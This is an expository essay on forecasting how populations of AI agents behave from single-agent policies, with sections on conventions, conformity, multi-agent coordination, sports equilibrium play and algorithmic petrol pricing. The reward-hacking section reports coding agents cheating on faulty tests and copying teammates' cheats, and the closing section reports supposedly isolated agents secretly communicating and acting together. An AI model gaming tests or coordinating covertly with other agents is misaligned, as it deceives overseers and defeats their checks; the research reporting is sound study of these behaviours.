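When a language model with fixed weights plays a game, only its context changes, so researchers can try to measure its response to each context in advance. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt shows an agent only its own last five interactions and does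 not mention a population.

Populations of each of the four models tested came to agree on one name. When the only names were Q and M, none of the models clearly favoured either name in its first choice, but populations settled on one more often than the other. The policy of Llama 3.1 70B shows how this can happen.

| What the agent remembers | Probability of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.508 |
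| Chose Q, partner chose M | 0.951 |
| Chose M, partner chose Q | 0.005 |
| Chose Q then M, mismatched both times | 0.549 |
| Chose M then Q, mismatched both times | 0.848 |

After one mismatch, the agent nearly always switches to its partner's name, whichever name that was. After two, its response depends on the names. An agent that chose M and then Q returns to M 85 percent of the time, while one that chose Q and then M returns to Q only 45 percent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the probability of choosing M in the third interaction is 0.563. Every extra choice of M puts M into another agent's memory, so the small imbalance grows.

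The same bias affects how easily a settled convention can change. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other name. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the name. One convention among Llama 3.1 agents collapsed without any such agents.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), shows that collective bias can be deduced from isolated agents with enough measurements. It follows up on work by Flint Ashery and colleagues, who concluded that this was hard. With two names and a memory of five interactions, an agent has 1,365 possible memory states. The researchers extracted the model's probabilities of choosing each name in every state, then simulated populations that chose names with those probabilities. For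 three combinations of model and word pair, they also ran populations of the models themselves, and the results closely matched the simulations across group sizes.

Agents' first choices alone poorly predicted which word a population would settle on. For one pair of words, four models had almost identical initial preferences, but populations built from two of the models settled on one word, and populations built from the other two settled on the other. For another pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, while groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

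The table also made it possible to simulate much larger groups. If xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j, then in a very large population

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Under this equation, agents that start with empty memories usually settle on one particular word. In a small group, a few early chance matches can lead them to the other word instead. For one word pair, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 percent in the smallest groups shown to 100 percent in the largest. The population size needed for a certain outcome ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no single population size makes the average safe to use.

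The simulations in the paper used only probabilities measured on a single model, so a press statement from City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, overstates the case when it claims that no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal such outcomes. The practical difficulty is the number of measurements, because with ten names instead of two, a memory of five interactions has about ten billion possible states, and agents that exchange free text have far more.

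### Opinions and tipping points

Far fewer measurements are enough if agents respond only to a total. In experiments by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, 50 copies of a language model each hold one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, a randomly chosen agent learns what all the others currently support and states its own opinion. It remembers nothing from earlier steps. Let m be the share supporting A minus the share supporting B. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing A nearly always followed

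P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]} = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(m + h)))

This has the same form as the logit response. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its own bias. In a large population, m settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)], and this equation can have more than one solution.

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent facing an evenly split group chooses A 60 percent of the time, and a large population that starts evenly split ends up with about 99 percent supporting A. But if more than about 60 percent support B at the start, the population settles at about 97 percent for B. With h = 0.3, the bias is strong enough that only the state favouring A is stable. Testing one agent with an evenly split group would show a preference for A in both cases, but would not reveal that the population can settle on B when h = 0.1.

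De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for each model and pair of opinions, and used them to predict which populations could get stuck on the opinion that the model disfavours. They then started populations with 95 percent of agents holding that opinion. The predictions correctly separated the populations that kept it from those that switched to the other one. In another test, they took a population of 50 and added 35 agents that never changed their opinion. The population switched sides and did not switch back after they removed those agents, although none of its members remembered the episode.

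This is good evidence that isolated policies can predict a group, but the set-up is favourable because every agent sees all the others and the prompt contains little besides their opinions. The paper also defines a group as misaligned when its opinion is the opposite of the one it would reach from an even split, whether or not people would consider the group's opinion wrong.

### Cheating and the limits of an average

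Agents that share work can influence one another without stating an opinion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to write code to fit the tests, and to report any problem they could not solve. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and preregistered the designs and analyses.

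Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' previous programs. Ninety-four percent of agents cheated when the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

Part of the rise from 7 to 94 percent comes from the team instructions, which also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the first one raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent, and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

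A cheat in the record seems both to act as permission and to show agents how to cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

The effect lasted as long as the agent's context did. When agents got a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively.

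Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw its six neighbours' latest programs without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents never did. On the first problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

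The planted cheater cannot have caused most of the early cheating. It had only six neighbours among the 191 agents that were free to choose, so at most 3 percent of them could have copied it in the first round. Many of the other early cheaters may have been responding to honest neighbours whose programs failed. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. The comparison of 44 percent with 2 percent is also weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

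A model that tracks only the population's average has difficulty representing effects that pass between neighbours. Suppose agents cheat with probability 0.44 if at least one neighbour cheated in the last round and 0.02 otherwise, and that 19 of the 256 agents have just cheated. In half of Vaid's network designs, the agents sat on a triangular grid.

| Where the 19 cheaters are | Agents with a cheating neighbour | Expected cheaters next round |
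|---|---|---|
| Together in one compact patch | 37 | 21 |
| Scattered at random | About 95 | About 45 |

The average is 7.4 percent in both rows, so a mean-field model based on it would make the same forecast for both. In the patch, most of the cheaters' neighbours are also cheaters, so few new agents see a cheat. This suggests that cheating should spread less in the grids than in networks with reshuffled links. It reached 26 percent of agents in the grids and 34 percent in the reshuffled networks, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

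The experiments with planted records measure one agent's policy under different conditions. Such measurements, combined with a map of who sees whom, might make it possible to predict how cheating spreads, but Vaid did not attempt this. The 7 percent rate for agents working alone would not be enough to make that prediction.

An average can also hide which agents received the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose where to send requests and did better when they spread the requests well. Each agent's prompt included a number. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, each had a different one. Across the 24 groups, both conditions used the same set of prompts.

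With OpenAI's Sol model, agents sent 160 of 216 requests to option A when the numbers were the same and 158 when they were different. No group completed all eight jobs when the numbers were the same, but nine groups did when they were different. Agents with identical prompts tended to make the same choice. A forecaster who had measured the policy for each prompt, and knew which prompts went to which group, could have anticipated the difference in completion, but not one who knew only the average rate of choosing A.

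### One agent for everyone or one each

When agents act for different people, each may know only its own user's needs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. Each action changed what was left for others, for example by spending part of the budget or filling an appointment.

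The next table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams. Larger teams also had a problem with the computing budget. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop.

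The single agent didn't need to coordinate, and it also saw every user's request. The clinic scenarios help to separate these two advantages. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, the gap nearly disappeared for GPT-5.6-terra (90 percent in both cases) but not for Opus 5 (83 percent for one agent and 71 percent for the team). When the facts arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all of them in 80 percent of the cases where a patient missed the deadline. Having the information was therefore often not enough to make the agents act on it.

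Clearer instructions helped more than merging the agents did. Opus 5's success rate rose to 95 percent when the team's agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The ordinary single agent's rate was 84 percent.

No one could have predicted these results from tests of isolated agents without also knowing how the agents were connected. For the budget and the merge queue, Paliskara and colleagues also tested an agent working for one user with no competition, but in such a test the agent never faces a situation where another agent has taken what it needs. Measuring a policy for every possible exchange of messages would be impractical.

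The effect of messages also depends on when the agent reads them. In the group orders and bookings, a user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of completed team runs. But it had entered that agent's context in only 47 to 67 percent, because the agent could place the order before reading its messages. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule. Both sets of reruns used the same model weights, but the rule changed what the agent had observed by the time it acted. In a partially observable stochastic game, that is part of the environment, not the policy.

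## Observation of sport, markets and deployed agents

Outside the laboratory, researchers do not set the payoffs and usually see only what agents did and what happened next. They can still test predictions that hold whatever the exact payoffs are, including two in professional sport.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

A footballer taking a penalty aims for one side of the goal, and the goalkeeper must choose a side before seeing where the ball will go. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, tested whether professionals choose sides as equilibrium predicts. *Data*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the scoring rates from the study's 1,417 kicks.

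| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker aims right | 93% | 70% |

If goalkeepers went left half the time, kicks to the right would score 81.5 percent of the time and kicks to the left 76.5 percent, so kickers should always aim right. In equilibrium, goalkeepers go left with probability 0.42, and kicks to either side score 79.6 percent of the time. Kickers aim left with probability 0.38, so goalkeepers also do equally well on either side.

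In equilibrium, therefore, both of an agent's actions succeed equally often, and the agent's choices form no pattern over time, since an opponent could exploit one. Equal success is mainly evidence about how the opponent plays, because a kicker who always aims right scores exactly as often as one who mixes, as long as goalkeepers keep to a probability of 0.42.

Palacios-Huerta found that both predictions held. He could reject equal scoring rates at the 5 percent level for only two of 22 regular kickers, and chance would produce about one rejection. But each kicker took few penalties. If a kicker takes 12 penalties to the left and 20 to the right and scores 80 percent of them, the difference between the two scoring rates has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Each kicker also faced different goalkeepers, whose equilibrium probabilities may differ.

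Tennis provides many more repetitions between the same two people. The server usually aims for the left or right edge of the target area, and the receiver tries to guess which. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, analysed 3,026 first serves from ten matches, most of them finals of major tournaments. They divided the serves into 40 groups by server and half of the court. Players won 64 percent of points after serving left and 65 percent after serving right. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level in one of the 40 groups, and two would be expected by chance.

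The same test gave a very different result for an earlier laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 50 people played 105 rounds of a card game with a random equilibrium. Success rates differed significantly for ten of them, four times as many as expected by chance. Professionals have practised for years and play for much more than O'Neill's five cents a round, which may explain the difference. However, both groups switched actions too often for their choices to be random.

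Ten matches are too few to detect moderate mistakes by receivers. Walker and Wooders give an example in which receivers should expect a serve to the left two thirds of the time. If they expected it half the time, serves to the left would win 68.5 percent of points and serves to the right 61 percent, but the test would miss the difference 42 percent of the time.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the study with 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches. On men's first serves from the right-hand half of the court, players won 65.0 percent of points when they served left and 64.7 percent when they served right. The researchers tested each match separately so that opposite errors in different matches could not cancel out, and found no evidence against equal success among men. This result is strong evidence for equal success because, in simulations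 with a similar number of serves, the test detected a gap of only 0.75 percentage points 85 percent of the time.

Women's results fitted less closely, at 57.9 and 56.6 percent for the same serves. The test includes a random element, so its result can change from run to run. It rejected equal success on women's first serves in 45 percent of runs. It clearly rejected equal success against receivers in the lower-ranked half of the women in the data, but not against those in the upper half.

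Men and women both switched the direction of their serves more often than they would have at random. The average correlation between the directions of successive first serves was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. Some of this is because the sequences are short, since random sequences of 30 serves would average about −0.03, but the researchers' test for patterns allows for length and still rejects randomness. Even if the full correlation is real, it would do little to help a receiver predict the next serve. If servers chose both sides equally often, a receiver who always expected a switch would be right about 54 percent of the time against men and about 57 percent against women.

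### Evidence against equilibrium in sport

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reach a different conclusion about top players. They count serves at the receiver's body as a third direction, and let the chance of winning a point depend on the score and the directions of the previous two first serves. For example, a player may serve more accurately when repeating a serve, or the receiver may return a repeated serve better. If so, equilibrium play can follow some pattern over time, and the frequent switching need not be a mistake.

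Their tests, however, reject equal success for most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. Equal success can fail even if left and right serves win equally often overall. Suppose a player who has just served left wins 68 percent of points by serving left again and 62 percent by serving right, while after a serve to the right, serving right again wins 68 percent and serving left wins 62 percent. If these situations are equally common and the player picks each side half the time in both, each direction wins 65 percent overall, but the player could win more points by repeating the last direction.

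Anderson and colleagues also calculated each server's best response to the receiver's current behaviour. For Nadal serving to Djokovic, this response would raise the chance of winning a game from 71 to 91.5 percent. Small improvements on each point produce larger ones over a game. For example, a player who wins 55 percent of points wins 62.3 percent of games. But the calculation assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, and the researchers advise against using the strategy because a receiver would eventually learn it. Choosing the direction that looks best in each of hundreds of situations also exaggerates the gain when the estimates contain errors. The gains remained when the researchers allowed for this uncertainty, so the evidence that these players could improve is stronger than the evidence for the exact amount.

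Mistaken beliefs seem to explain most of the shortfall. In the model that best fits most players, they try to win the current point and respond almost optimally to wrong estimates of their chances with each serve. Such a player has a stable policy but lacks the accurate beliefs that equilibrium requires.

Results from other sports are also mixed, and they show that experience and high stakes do not guarantee equilibrium play. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both alternated their choices too much. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimated that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

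### Recovering payoffs from choices

Sports researchers know that players want to win, but economists studying firms or commuters often have to infer payoffs from behaviour. They could just record how often agents take each action in each state, but those frequencies may change when the rules do. Knowing the payoffs would help to predict those changes.

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, introduced a way to do this without solving the agents' planning problem for every possible set of payoffs. It assumes that agents choose the best action after receiving private payoff shocks. If the shocks produce a logit response, then

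ln[P(send) / P(wait)] = λ[v(send) − v(wait)]

where v is an action's expected payoff, including its effect on the future. On the shared server from earlier sections, urgent agents send with probability 0.731 when traffic is 0.5. The log odds are ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, so with λ = 1, sending has a payoff advantage of 1. If agents care only about the current round, adding back the known traffic cost of 2 gives a job value of 3. For relaxed agents the log odds are −1, so a job is worth 1 to them.

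Choices depend only on the product of λ and the payoff advantage, so researchers usually fix λ and measure payoffs relative to the shocks.

If agents also care about later rounds, the calculation must include what each action does to their future. Let V(x) be the expected value of being in state x before the shocks arrive. With λ = 1,

V(x) = v(x, wait) − ln P(wait | x) + a constant

An agent that nearly always waits gains little from having another option, so the logarithm is close to zero, while one that rarely waits must have a much better alternative. Researchers can use this formula to calculate differences in future value from choice frequencies alone.

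On the server, the payoff for waiting is 0, and an agent that waits is urgent in the next round whatever its present state. The value v(x, wait) is therefore the same in both states, and

V(relaxed) − V(urgent) = ln P(wait | urgent) − ln P(wait | relaxed) = ln(0.269/0.731) = −1

Being relaxed in the next round is worth 1 less than being urgent. Sending makes an agent relaxed, so it lowers the agent's discounted future payoff by γ, the discount factor. The immediate payoff from sending must therefore be higher by γ to produce the same choices.

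| Assumed γ | Value of an urgent job | Value of a relaxed job | Urgent agents that send | Urgent agents that send in their last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 73.1% | 87.0% |

All three rows predict the same choices in ordinary rounds, for both relaxed and urgent agents, so researchers cannot infer both payoffs and patience from those rounds, however much data they collect. The last column shows what happens when some agents learn that they are about to leave the server. Sending no longer reduces their future payoffs, and only patient agents change what they do. Researchers can use this response to estimate γ, provided that the expected departure does not also affect the value of a job.

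The table also relies on a payoff of 0 for waiting in both states. If waiting had an unknown negative payoff for urgent agents, an observer could not separate that payoff from the value of a job using their choices alone.

Problems with no final round are harder, because an action's effects can continue indefinitely. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, published in 1994, uses simulated future choices to estimate these effects. Patrick Bajari, Lanier Benkard and Jonathan Levin applied a similar idea to games between firms in 2007:

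1. Estimate every firm's policy from how often it takes each action in each observed state, and estimate how states change.
2. Simulate the market forward under these policies to find what each firm would earn under different possible payoffs.
3. Repeat the simulation with one firm following a different policy.
4. Look for payoffs under which each firm's estimated policy does at least as well as the alternatives.

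The researchers estimate the other firms' policies from the data, so they never have to compute an equilibrium. But they must assume that the firms they pool are playing the same equilibrium, and that the data include every lasting influence on a firm's choices. If half the agents in some state always send and the other half never do, the pooled frequency of sending is 0.5 and the log odds are zero. The method would then treat every agent as indifferent on average, although none of them is.

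These methods also assume that agents best-respond to correct beliefs, so a good fit is not evidence that they do. Suppose an urgent job is worth 3, and urgent agents care only about the current round but overestimate traffic as 0.75. They expect sending to cost 3, so they are indifferent and send half the time. A researcher who knows that the cost is really 2, and assumes the agents know it too, would conclude that the job is worth 2. Anderson and colleagues could identify wrong beliefs in tennis because they did not have to estimate what the players wanted.

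### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority, which makes them available to drivers and competitors. In 2017, pricing software that learns from costs, sales and rivals' prices became widely available to stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins (retail price minus wholesale price).

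There was no public record of which stations used the software, so the researchers had to infer it from prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four signs they looked for:

- how often a station changed its price in a day;
- how quickly it responded to competitors;
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
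- how strongly it responded to local weather.

For each sign, they found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classified a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

A station might adopt software for reasons that also affect its margins, such as a new manager. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This works if a brand's support for the software affects a station's margin only by making adoption more likely. It would fail if brands that supported the software also changed their pricing in other ways at that time.

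By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher if all had adopted than if none had, but did not rise if only some had. The software probably raised margins mainly by weakening competition, because better forecasts of demand should also have helped stations without competitors.

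The average effect depends on how the researchers identify adopters. In a working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three signs instead of four, classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters, and estimated an average margin increase of 9 percent. The result for two-station markets was much more stable. In the working paper, they estimated a margin increase of 38 percent, or 3.2 cents per litre, when both stations adopted, and found no change when only one did.

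The working paper also found that after both stations in a market had adopted the programs, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its price increases. Margins began to rise about a year after adoption. The researchers suggest that the programs had learned that undercutting a rival is not profitable.

Faster responses could have this effect even without learning. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents. One cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, earning €18 an hour instead of €10, until the other matches the cut. After that, each earns €9 an hour. Over a 16-hour day, the cut raises the first station's profit only if its rival takes more than about 1 hour and 47 minutes to respond. A program with a fixed rule to match every cut within minutes would remove the reason to undercut it.

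The year-long delay fits gradual learning better than a fixed rule, but station owners may also have taken time to trust the software or change its settings. Clark and Ershov note that researchers cannot see which software competitors use. Two stations might run separate programs that learned to avoid price wars, or they might use one supplier whose program draws on data from both. The policy remains unknown because it assigns probabilities to prices based on inputs that outsiders do not see, such as sales. The field data are much better evidence about how widespread adoption affects margins than about how the programs choose prices.

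Since 1 April 2026, German fuel stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026), an early evaluation, estimates that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, with no significant effect on diesel. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day, so the responses measured between 2016 and 2018 may be a poor guide to what the same software would do today.

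### Agents assumed to be isolated

Petrol stations observe one another through public prices, but agents may also share information without a forecaster knowing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them had gone on to act together.

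A model that treated these agents as independent would have badly misjudged the group. If, for example, tests of isolated agents had shown that each had a 1 percent chance of taking some action, a forecaster who assumed independence would have expected about 12 of 1,200 agents to take it and considered 700 practically impossible.

Each agent could still have followed a stable policy. The mistake would be in the forecaster's model of what the agents observed, because their histories included messages from other agents.
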